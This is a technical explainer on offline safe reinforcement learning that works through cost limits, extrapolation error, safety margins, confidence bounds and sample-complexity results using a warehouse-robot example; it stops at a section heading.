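# Conservatism and safety margins in offline safe reinforcement learning under distribution shift

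## Learning a policy from fixed data under a cost limit

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from recorded experience alone, and the behaviour it learns must keep some measure of harm below a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, receiving a reward and adjusting. The offline version learns without this trial and error, so it suits work where trials are dangerous or expensive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, where hospitals hold plenty of records but could not let a half-trained program treat patients.

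Without trials, an algorithm can only estimate how much harm its new behaviour will do. If it aims exactly at the limit and the estimate is too low, the behaviour breaks the limit. Many methods therefore aim below the limit or overestimate harm on purpose. That caution reduces how much useful work the behaviour does, and too much of it can leave no acceptable behaviour.

### Reward, cost and the limit

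At each step, a delivery robot in a warehouse, for example, is in a state (its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action, such as turning or accelerating. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The next state depends on the current state and action, and partly on chance. Each step also produces a reward, which is positive when the robot makes progress on a delivery, and a cost, which is 1 if the robot touches something it should not and 0 otherwise.

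An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot's expected cost per episode may be at most 25. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei used the same figures for Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid.

The sum of rewards over an episode is the reward return, and the sum of costs is the cost return. Many papers weight later steps less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that whatever happens t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as what happens now. The standard model with all these parts is the constrained Markov decision process, and its problem reads:

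maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ κ

Here r is the reward, c the cost, E the average over many episodes under the policy, and κ the cost limit. The meaning of κ depends on whether costs are discounted. Ray and colleagues add up costs without discounting, so their limit of 25 allows one contact every 40 steps. With γ = 0.99, the same steady rate of contact gives a discounted total of 2.5, so a limit of 25 on the discounted sum would be ten times as loose.

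Ray and colleagues argue for a cost limit rather than a penalty subtracted from the reward for each contact, because a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the wanted level of safety. A penalty that is too small gives an unsafe robot, and one that is too large may keep the robot from learning anything. They also point out that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer, and a limit expresses this directly.

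A limit on the expected total is a soft constraint, so single episodes can exceed it. Suppose the robot finishes nine episodes in ten without any contact and makes 200 contacts in the tenth. Its average is 20, so it meets the limit. A hard constraint forbids violation in any state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the hard constraint and defines a state as feasible if some policy, starting there, can satisfy the constraint at every later step. A robot sliding towards a shelf too fast to stop is in an infeasible state even though it has not yet touched anything. Limits on the probability of a high total, or on the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, fall between the soft and hard constraints. Most of the offline literature uses the soft constraint.

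### Learning without trying

In the offline setting, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, and nobody runs the new policy until training is over. Each step in the dataset records a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. For the warehouse, this might be two years of logs from several human operators and an old controller. Whatever produced the logs is called the behaviour policy. It is usually a mixture of policies, and usually unknown.

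Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions. A policy that improves on the operators has to act differently from them, but the logs show only what followed from the operators' own actions. The resulting difference between the states and actions in the data and those the new policy visits is called policy shift, and it can be severe even with excellent data. Levine and colleagues cite a result about imitation in which a learner knows the correct action for every recorded state and errs with probability ε on states like those. Over H steps, the best possible guarantee on its number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can carry it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If the learner can also collect correct answers in the states it actually reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, H²ε is 100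 mistakes and Hε is 0.1. These are worst cases, and a policy in a warehouse where mistakes are easy to recover from would do much better.

Deployment shift occurs when the environment changes between recording the data and using the policy. For example, the warehouse might get a smoother floor, or twice as many people might walk through it. Policy shift, by contrast, occurs even if nothing in the building changes. Staying close to the recorded behaviour reduces policy shift but doesn't address changes in the environment, such as a more slippery floor.

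The most common remedy is nonetheless to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, and Keswani and colleagues add a second constraint that limits how far the two may differ. This constraint can conflict with the cost limit. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider data from a mixture of safe and unsafe policies. Suppose half the warehouse logs come from careful operators with 5 contacts per episode and half from reckless ones with 65. A policy that reproduces the mixture makes about 35 contacts per episode and breaks the limit of 25. Deleting the reckless logs fixes that, but if the reckless operators were also the fast ones, it removes their quickest moves too. Xu and colleagues want a policy that combines good stretches from both groups. Such a policy matches neither group's behaviour as a whole, so it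 reintroduces policy shift.

### How a cost critic goes wrong

To choose actions, the algorithm needs to know what each will cost later on. A cost critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts this: Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training does not wait for an episode to end. It uses the Bellman backup, which sets the value of one step from the value of the next:

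Q_c(s, a) ← c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action the new policy would take there. The logs contain c and s′ but not a′.

Suppose every operator in the logs braked when the robot approached a parked trolley, but the new policy squeezes past. Squeezing past is an out-of-distribution action, one the data contain rarely or never in that state, so the critic extrapolates its value from other situations. If the true future cost is 12 and the critic's value is 2, the backup gives the preceding step, which is in the logs, a future cost of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 instead of 11.88. The error is 9.8 one step further back and about 9 ten steps back from the trolley. One wrong extrapolation therefore makes well-recorded stretches of corridor look safe.

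Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error. It can arise because data are missing, because a few recorded outcomes misrepresent a random environment, or because training fits the critic best where the data are dense, which may not be where the new policy goes. In one experiment, two copies of the same learning algorithm trained on the same data from a simulated hopping robot, but only one copy had controlled the robot to collect those data. The other copy performed far worse in every trial. When they instead gave the algorithm a million steps from an expert, it soon drifted to actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

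These experiments measured only reward, but a cost critic uses the same backup and so has the same weakness. Online training partly corrects it, because the robot tries to squeeze past, hits the trolley, and the next update raises the cost estimate. Offline, that collision never enters the data, so the low estimate makes the action attractive, and further training reinforces the error. More logs of the same kind do not necessarily help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which performance rises and then collapses as training continues, and larger datasets generally did not prevent the collapse.

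### Pessimism in two directions

The usual answer to unreliable estimates is pessimism, which means assuming low reward and high cost where data are scarce.

The direction of an estimation error matters because optimisation favours errors of one sign. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each is independently estimated at 8 or 12 with equal chance. An algorithm that picks the action with the lower estimate will pick an 8 three times in four, so its predicted cost averages 9, even though each estimate is right on average. If the estimates were of reward and the algorithm picked the higher one, its prediction would average 11. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the effect on cost by comparing critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes. For two established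 algorithms, the predictions were consistently too low across several environments. Both algorithms were training online, with fresh data arriving continually. Offline training adds extrapolation error to this bias.

Many algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower value. Doing the same for cost would produce underestimates, so Xu and colleagues use this method only for reward. The same logic applies to hazard critics, which predict the worst future violation instead of the total cost. Keswani and colleagues take the higher of two hazard critics and the lower of two reward critics.

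### A price on cost

Most algorithms handle the limit by turning it into a price. They maximise

(expected reward) − λ · (expected cost − κ)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. If a delivered parcel earns 1 point and λ is 0.2, each contact costs the robot 0.2 points. A shortcut worth 0.1 points is then a good deal if it brings a contact with probability 0.3 (expected charge 0.06) and a bad one at probability 0.6 (charge 0.12). Training moves the price as well as the policy: λ rises while the estimated cost exceeds κ and falls when there is room to spare. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), an early treatment of the offline problem, describes this as a game between a player who picks the policy and a player who picks λ, with the solution at the point where neither can do better.

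This arrangement suits fixed data. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) use the multiplier λ to replace each recorded reward r with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ), then run an ordinary offline algorithm on the altered logs. The term (1 − γ)κ is the cost allowed per step. For the discounted warehouse limit of 2.5, it is 0.025, or one contact in 40 steps, as before.

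At the optimum, λ is also the reward lost per unit by which the limit tightens, provided that some policy can stay strictly below the limit (the largest margin by which a policy can do so is called the Slater constant). At λ = 0.2, lowering the robot's target from 25 to 20 reduces reward by about 1 point per episode, and by more if λ rises as the target falls. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, reports that one Lagrangian algorithm earned lower rewards under tighter limits, as expected. Imposing any limit at all can greatly reduce reward. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, the Lagrangian version of one common online algorithm removed about 97% of the unconstrained version's excess over the limit and kept 24% of its reward.

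The weak point of Lagrangian methods offline is the cost estimate used to update λ. If the critic estimates a cost of 20, the true cost is 30, and the limit lies between them, λ falls even though the policy breaks the limit. Chemingui and colleagues describe off-policy evaluation, the estimation of a policy's cost from another policy's data, as highly unstable. They report that Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate offline or settle on overly cautious policies that earn almost no reward.

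### Why the cost estimate has to be right

Errors in estimated reward and errors in estimated cost have different effects. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains that ranking the options correctly may be enough for reward, whereas a cost limit relies on the estimated value itself. Suppose the robot has two routes with true rewards of 10 and 7, and the critic estimates 14 and 11. The robot still picks the better route. Now suppose the first route's true cost is 28, the critic estimates 22, and the limit lies between them. The robot takes a route that breaks the limit, even if the critic underestimates every other route's cost by 6 too and so ranks them all correctly.

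Reward and cost errors still have different effects when a Lagrange multiplier λ combines the two estimates. If every reward estimate doubles, λ doubles too, so the best policy under the limit stays the same. If every cost estimate is halved, the robot may make 50 contacts while its predicted cost is 25. Reward errors can still do harm because extrapolation error differs between actions and can change their ranking, as the hopping robot showed. But a wrong ranking only loses reward, while a low cost estimate can lead the policy to break the cost limit, the one requirement the designer kept separate from reward.

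The safety margin Δ is the distance between the cost limit κ and the lower cost a method aims for. A designer can set the margin explicitly by tightening the limit, for example by training the robot for a cost of 20 in the hope that it stays within 25. An implicit margin leaves the limit at 25 and inflates the cost estimate instead. Lee and colleagues do this by keeping an upper estimate of the cost below the limit, an idea borrowed from confidence bounds. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains the critic with an asymmetric error measure chosen to avoid underestimates.

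Under a cost limit of 25, a policy whose predicted cost is inflated by 6 units has to aim for 19, just as it would with an explicit margin of 6. A policy that keeps to well-recorded corridors may have its predicted cost inflated by only 1 unit, so it can aim for 24. An explicit margin of 5 would hold both policies to 20. An implicit margin can therefore be larger where the data are thin. Theorists measure this data coverage with a concentrability coefficient. However, the size of an implicit margin in contacts per episode depends on the critic and its settings, so a designer cannot simply read it off. And because the inflation comes from the old logs, it need not grow when the environment changes, for example when the floor is polished.

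## Why a policy that meets the limit on paper tends to exceed it in use

A policy's true cost is its average cost over all the episodes it could run, and an algorithm has to estimate that average from a limited number of them. Suppose the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and the algorithm adjusts the warehouse robot's policy until the estimate is exactly at the limit of 25 contacts. The true cost exceeds the limit whenever the estimate is too low, which is half the time. More data makes the typical violation smaller but no less frequent. Algorithms tend to finish at the limit because faster routes usually bring more contacts, so staying below it usually means giving up reward.

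Choosing among many policies makes a violation more likely still. Suppose 100 policies each have a true cost of 27 contacts, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. A policy passes if its estimate is 25 or less. Each has a probability of about 0.16 of passing, so about 16 of these unsafe policies pass, and the chance that none does is roughly 3 in 100 million. The estimates of the policies that pass average about 24, and the lowest of the 100 is typically about 22. An algorithm that picks the policy with the lowest estimate would therefore typically predict about 22 contacts, when the true cost is 27.

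*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis. In its example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry, the highest of three estimates for equally good options is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) extended the argument to options accepted because their estimates clear a threshold. A cost limit is also such a threshold, except that a policy is accepted when its estimated cost is below the limit.

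In practice, the errors are not independent, because the algorithm evaluates all its policies on the same logs. A hundred near-copies of one policy share most of their error, so they amount to only a few independent draws. But training a neural network passes through far more than 100 policies and moves towards those whose errors make them look better than they are.

### How large the margin has to be

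Suppose for the moment that someone could run the new policy for n independent episodes, each with a cost between 0 and R. Let μ be the true cost and X̄ the average over the n episodes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average is too low by t or more:

P(μ − X̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/R²)

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applied to e raised to the power s(μ − X̄), for any positive s, it bounds the probability by e^(−st) times the mean of that exponential. Because every cost lies in an interval of width R, the mean is at most e^(s²R²/8n). The choice s = 4nt/R² makes the product smallest and gives the inequality. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for t gives the safety margin:

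Δ = R · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

If the robot shuts down after its 100th contact, R is 100. With 400 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 6.1, so the robot has to average 18.9 contacts or fewer to qualify under the limit of 25. Four times as many episodes would halve the margin, and reducing it to one contact would take about 15,000 episodes.

This margin is valid only for a single policy chosen before anyone looks at the data. For a choice among 1,000 policies, the simplest correction allows each a failure probability of δ/1,000, so that the chance of any failure stays below δ. The margin then rises to about 11.1 and the target falls to 13.9. For a million policies the margin would be 14.5, since it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. But a neural network can represent too many policies to count, which is one reason to test the finished policy on separate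 data instead.

### Reweighting the logs

Offline, nobody runs the new policy, and the logs show the costs of the operators' behaviour. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each recorded episode's cost by a weight:

w = ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ)

Here π is the new policy, β is the behaviour policy, and the product runs over all steps of the episode. An episode that is twice as probable under π as under β counts double. The weighted average is unbiased if β gives some probability to every action π might take. Computing it also requires the action probabilities under β, which must be estimated when the behaviour policy is that of human operators.

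If the weights go up to 5, a weighted cost can range from 0 to 500, and the single-policy margin for 400 episodes grows fivefold to about 30.6. That is more than the limit, so no policy can qualify, not even one whose weighted cost is zero in every recorded episode. Bringing the margin back down to 6.1 would take 10,000 episodes.

A maximum weight of 5 is also optimistic for the warehouse. If the new policy makes each recorded action 1% more probable than the operators did, the weight after 1,000 steps is about 21,000. To keep the weight below 5, the ratio per step can average no more than about 1.0016, so the new policy can differ from the operators very slightly at every step or by a large amount at one or two.

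Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how loose a lower bound on a policy's return can be, even for short episodes. They used 100,000 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with each attempt limited to 20 steps. They scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1. The importance-weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but one could have exceeded a billion. Because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of possible values, it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is useless because the return was already known to be at least zero.

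*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) argues that the weights' range must grow with episode length, no matter how much safe data the logs contain. It instead proposes selecting whole zero-cost trajectories and training a policy to imitate them. If each of N trajectories comes from a safe expert with probability q, the chance of having nothing to select is at most (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 0.05 and 100 trajectories, that is 0.6%. In the benchmarks it uses, 9% to 52% of trajectories are safe. However, pure imitation cannot combine the good stretches of different operators, which Xu and colleagues wanted to do, and a policy that imitates imperfectly can still drift into unfamiliar states.

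### Narrower margins and what they assume

Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, in which half the episodes cost nothing and half cost the maximum. Most policies are steadier than that. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved, takes advantage of this by using the sample variance V. Its margin is:

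√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The range now matters only in the second term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Student's t-test doesn't use the range and assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the recorded episodes, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary.

The table compares the margins for 400 episodes and δ = 0.05. It assumes a standard deviation of 10 contacts for unweighted costs and 40 for costs with weights of up to 5.

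| Method | Margin, plain costs | Margin, weighted costs | Assumption besides independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.1 | 30.6 | Known range |
| Empirical Bernstein | 3.5 | 16.2 | Known range |
| Student's t | 0.8 | 3.3 | Normally distributed sample averages |
| Bootstrap | Near 0.8 | Near 3.3, more if costs are skewed | A sample that represents rare, large values |

With weights, the empirical Bernstein bound makes certification possible but sets the target at 8.8 contacts, whereas the t-test allows 21.7. Most of that difference comes from assumptions about episodes that the sample might have missed. Suppose one episode in 1,000 has a weighted cost of 10,000. These episodes add 10 contacts to the true cost, but a sample of 400 episodes has about a two-in-three chance of containing none, in which case neither the t-test nor the bootstrap would detect the added cost.

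The same gap is much less dangerous when the quantity is a reward. Thomas and colleagues wanted a lower bound on reward, and a sample that misses the rare large values gives a low average, which errs on the safe side. They deliberately capped the Mountain Car returns at about 100. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped returns is also valid for the real ones. Their bound was 0.154, close to the average of 0.191, while the ordinary empirical Bernstein bound on the same data was −129,703. Capping weighted costs would also lower their mean, so an upper bound on the capped costs would not be valid for the real ones.

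A designer can get around this by counting avoided contacts (100 minus the cost) and bounding that count from below. But the weights then multiply a number around 80 instead of around 20, which increases the variance. Results on lower bounds for reward therefore do not carry over to cost limits without some loss.

### Testing on data kept aside

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) built these bounds into a complete algorithm. The algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. It searches the training set for a single candidate policy, computes a confidence bound for that candidate from the test set, and returns the policy only if the bound is acceptable. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". Because the test data played no part in choosing the candidate, a policy that looked good in training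 by chance has no advantage in the test. The bound therefore needs a margin for only one policy, however many the search considered. Testing two policies on the same data, and accepting either, could double the error rate.

The search has to account for the test. Suppose it picks the policy with the highest reward among those with an estimated cost of at most 25. That policy's estimated cost will usually be near 25, but the t-test in the table rejects any policy whose weighted average cost on the test data is above 21.7. The algorithm would return nothing even if a good policy with a cost of 15 existed. It couldn't just try again, because each further attempt on the same test data adds to the chance of error.

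The search therefore predicts the bound the test will compute, given the size of the test set. But if the search targets a cost of 21.7 and its estimate is exactly right, the average on the test data will still be too high to pass half the time. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) double the predicted t-test margin during the search. In the warehouse, this lowers the search's target to 18.4, and a policy whose true cost is 18.4 passes the test about 95% of the time. The real pass rate is lower because the search tends to select policies whose costs it has underestimated.

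That paper also put the idea in general form, as the Seldonian framework, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably. For a cost limit, g is the expected cost minus κ. The algorithm a, given a random dataset D, must satisfy:

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The requirement applies to the algorithm because a particular policy either meets the limit or does not. The algorithm may return no solution. Algorithms that use bounds such as Hoeffding's can satisfy the requirement exactly. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as the t-test's assumption of normality.

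The 5% in this guarantee is a share of all datasets, not of the policies that pass. If every policy the search can find breaks the limit, the algorithm may still return one for up to 1 dataset in 20, so every policy that passes is unsafe. The risk also accumulates over repeated tests. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds of improvement from 2δ to kδ. A warehouse that retrains every month at δ = 0.05 therefore has a yearly bound of 60%. Lowering that to 5% requires a δ of about 0.004 for each month's test, which raises the Hoeffding margin for 400 episodes from 6.1 to 8.3.

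### What the first experiments found

In the 2015 experiments, Thomas and colleagues required the new policy's reward to be at least as high as the old policy's, with δ = 0.05. On Mountain Car, the algorithm using the strict concentration bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but found safe improvements with 900. With few trajectories, the search tended to find candidates that looked excellent on the training data but failed the test. When the search was restricted to mixtures of the old and new policies, with proportions set by cross-validation, 400 trajectories were enough. A version that collects new data as it runs needed only about 50 with the bootstrap.

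In all these variants, false acceptances occurred in less than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in a small grid world or a digital marketing task. An error rate so far below the permitted 5% means that the tests rejected some policies that were good enough.

In the 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues tested a constraint separate from the reward, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The policy was a formula that set the insulin dose before a meal and had two adjustable numbers. The reward penalised blood sugar that was too high or too low, and the constraint required that low blood sugar be no more common than under the initial policy. The algorithm chose among 27 candidates, each covering a quarter of the range of settings that a physician might allow. Because the list was short, it tested every candidate on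 the same data and divided δ among the tests.

In 200 trials for one simulated patient, the algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. It found its first improvements with about a month of data, and always found one with five months or more. An otherwise identical algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. That algorithm became safe in 95% of trials at around 75 days of data. The constrained algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay. In another set of trials, the constraint was on high blood sugar, and every candidate either violated it or lowered the reward. In every one of those trials, the algorithm correctly returned no solution.

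The set-up made estimation easier, however. Each simulated day used one pair of settings, so the weight was a single ratio instead of a product over many steps. For each candidate, the estimate mainly averaged the days whose settings fell within that candidate's range, about a quarter of the total. An approximate model of the patient reduced the variance further. A robot that makes 1,000 decisions per episode would have none of these advantages unless its designer also restricted it to a few settings.

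### When the test returns nothing

An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" satisfies the Seldonian requirement, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. The practical objection is that real tests return this answer too often. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that bounds based on importance sampling can need prohibitive amounts of data, which rules out the strict ones in fields such as robotics where data are scarce. In *CSPI-MT*, Kallus (2024) similarly objects that safety checks lacking statistical power revert to the old policy too often.

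Thomas and colleagues limit the case for reverting to settings where an acceptable old policy exists. The argument is that reverting then does no harm, because that policy was already in use. The warehouse's old policy may not be acceptable, because the mixture of careful and reckless operators makes about 35 contacts per episode, which breaks the limit of 25. The fallback would have to be the careful operators' behaviour, at 5 contacts per episode, and that requires logs that show who was driving.

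Other methods try to get more out of the same data. Kallus uses the most powerful test available for large samples and applies it to several candidates. In the experiments, this found safe policies more often, especially under strict requirements and with noisy data, and kept the rate of wrong adoptions at the chosen level. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) leaves doubtful cases to the old policy and tests the resulting combination on held-out data. Both methods deal with single decisions, so they avoid the products of weights that make long episodes difficult. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy that is already safe, collects data with it, and sets part of the data aside for calibration. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split outside control problems, to harmful answers from language models.

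Another option is to fall back on the old policy one decision at a time. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which changes the old policy only where there are enough data. If an action appears fewer than a set number of times in a given state, the new policy keeps its old probability and gives the rest to the other action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the operators met a parked trolley 62 times, braked 60 times and squeezed past twice. With a threshold of 20, the new policy still squeezes past about 3% of the time, whatever the critic predicts.

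SPIBB therefore always returns a policy, though it may differ little from the old one. Theory gives a threshold for any chosen loss and confidence level, but *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) notes that practitioners often pick the threshold first and then calculate the loss it permits. That loss is measured against the old policy's reward. If the old policy already breaks the cost limit, copying its actions where data are scarce also reproduces the contacts they lead to.

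## What has been proved about the size and price of the margin

A test on held-out data can accept or reject a finished policy, but it doesn't measure how much the safety margin reduces reward or how much data an algorithm needs to find a safe, near-optimal policy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) answered both questions in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, for an easier setting than fixed logs. Their algorithm has a simulator and can sample the outcome of any action in any state as often as it needs.

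### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Vaswani and colleagues express the constraint as a second reward, between 0 and 1 per step, whose expected discounted total must be at least b. If the cost of each step is one minus that reward, the constraint limits the expected discounted cost to κ = 1/(1 − γ) − b, where 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible discounted total. Raising b by Δ lowers the cost limit to κ − Δ, so Δ is an explicit safety margin. The Slater constant ζ is κ minus the expected discounted cost of the safest possible policy.

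The paper distinguishes two goals, relaxed feasibility and strict feasibility. Both require a reward within ε of the best any policy can achieve under the limit. Relaxed feasibility lets the expected cost exceed the limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no excess.

A tolerance that is small compared with the maximum possible cost can be large compared with the limit. With γ = 0.99, a robot that touches something at every step has a discounted cost of 100, and the warehouse limit is 2.5. Setting the tolerance ε to 1 lets the cost reach 3.5, which is 35 contacts per 1,000 steps instead of 25. A designer can set a smaller tolerance for cost than for reward, but doing so takes more data.

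For either goal, the algorithm samples every state-action pair N times, estimates the transition probabilities, and uses a Lagrange multiplier λ to solve the constrained problem in the estimated model. It returns a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random before each run and follows it throughout.

For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm sets its cost target 3ε/8 above the limit κ, so that estimation errors don't exclude the best policy. Strict feasibility requires a target of κ − Δ, where Δ is at least as large as the amount by which the model may underestimate a policy's cost.

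### What tightening costs

The reward lost to a margin is easiest to see when the environment is known exactly. Suppose the best policy under the warehouse limit makes 25 contacts and delivers 34 parcels per episode. The safest policy, that of the careful operators, makes 5 contacts and delivers 30 parcels, so ζ is 20. To reach a target of 20 contacts, the robot can follow the careful policy in a random quarter of its episodes, which gives an average of 20 contacts and 33 parcels. The best policy for the lower target does at least as well, so a margin of 5 contacts reduces deliveries by at most one parcel per episode. In general, the loss is at most Δ/ζ times the difference in reward between the best policy and the safest one.

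At a margin of 20, the robot has to follow the careful policy all the time. At 21, the tightened problem is infeasible because no policy reaches the target, although many policies satisfy the real limit. Any margin larger than ζ makes the problem infeasible in this way. Choosing among 1,000 policies with 400 test episodes required a Hoeffding margin of 11.1 contacts. If people walked into the robot so often that even the safest policy made 15 contacts, ζ would be 10 and a margin of 11.1 would rule out every policy.

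Estimation errors raise the price. The proof by Vaswani and colleagues assumes enough samples that the model's cost estimates are within Δ of the truth for the policies that matter. The returned policy has an estimated cost of about κ − Δ or less, so its true cost is at most κ. (The proof reserves a small part of Δ for the error that remains because training stops after finitely many rounds.) The best policy under the real limit has a true cost of at most κ, but the model may put it as high as κ + Δ. The proof therefore compares the best rewards in the model under two targets that are 2Δ apart:

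best reward at κ − Δ ≥ best reward at κ + Δ − 2Δλ*

Here λ* is the optimal multiplier at the tighter target. The maximum of reward minus λ* times the excess cost equals the best reward at the tighter target. The best policy at the looser target has a cost that exceeds the tighter target by at most 2Δ, so its penalty is at most 2Δλ*, and the inequality follows.

The safest policy puts a ceiling on λ*. If Δ and the error in that policy's estimated cost add up to no more than ζ/2, the policy stays at least ζ/2 below the tightened target in the model. The Lagrangian credits it with λ* for each unit of that room. The credit, at least λ*ζ/2, cannot exceed the reward that the safest policy gives up compared with the best one, and that is at most about 1/(1 − γ). So λ* is at most about 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), and the reward loss from the margin is at most about

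4Δ / (ζ(1 − γ))

This is four times what the mixing argument gives when the safest policy earns no reward. One factor of two comes from allowing for errors in both directions, and the other from letting the margin and the errors take up half of ζ.

With γ = 0.9, total reward and total cost can each reach 10. The table shows the bound for a margin of 0.05 and how many times as much data strict feasibility requires.

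| Slater constant ζ | Reward loss from the margin, at most | Data factor for strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 20, so no information | 10,000 |

The actual loss of reward can be much smaller than the bound, because the bound must also hold when the safest policy earns no reward, as with a robot that stands still. In the warehouse, the careful policy delivers almost as many parcels as the best one, so each contact added to the margin reduces deliveries by only 0.2 parcels.

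### How much data zero violation takes

Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs this many simulated steps in total for relaxed feasibility:

SA log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

and this many for strict feasibility:

SA log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and δ sets the probability of failure. The relaxed bound matches the known requirement for problems with no constraint. It doesn't contain ζ, because raising the target creates slack even when the safest policy only just meets the original target.

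Strict feasibility multiplies the requirement by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). To keep the price of the margin below ε, Δ has to be proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the cost estimates have to be at least that accurate. As with the Hoeffding margin, a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. For γ = 0.9, ζ = 2 and ε = 1, the theorem's margin is 0.01, so the model has to predict cost to within about 0.01, while an error of 0.2 in reward is acceptable. (The theorem sets Δ at ε(1 − γ)ζ/20 and its proof uses half that value. The total reward loss stays below ε either way, so the discrepancy affects only constants.)

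When the cost limit is low, strict feasibility takes a lot of data, even if very safe policies exist. The quantity (1 − γ)ζ is the Slater constant as a share of the largest possible cost, and the data factor is one divided by the square of that share. Costs are never negative, so ζ cannot exceed the limit κ. The warehouse limit is 2.5% of the largest possible cost, so the factor is at least 1,600, and it is 2,500 if the safest policy makes 5 contacts. The formula covers costs that vary over the whole range. A robot that rarely touches anything has a much steadier cost, so it may need less data than the formula gives.

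Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the strict bound by more than logarithmic factors on the hardest problems. They built a family of environments that differ only in one transition probability. A cost error of ε(1 − γ)ζ is enough to make the best policy look infeasible, and giving up that policy loses about ε in reward. An algorithm that avoids both violations and large losses must distinguish between the environments, which takes the number of samples given by the formula. The result holds for γ close to 1 and small ε. It describes the worst case for a given ζ, so an ordinary problem may be much easier.

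The bounds show how the amount of data needed grows, but their constants are far too large for planning a project. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ζ = 2, ε = 1 and a 95% chance of success, the proof's constants require about 300 billion simulated steps per state-action pair under strict feasibility and about 270 million under relaxed feasibility.

The dependence on ζ also appears without discounting. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, studied limits on the long-run average cost per step, again with a simulator. Their relaxed bound is SA(B + H)/ε², where B bounds how long a policy takes to settle into the states it keeps revisiting and H bounds how much the starting state affects later totals. Strict feasibility again adds a factor of 1/ζ², and lower bounds show that it is unavoidable. Their margin, εζ/32, is also proportional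 to the Slater constant.

### From a simulator to fixed logs

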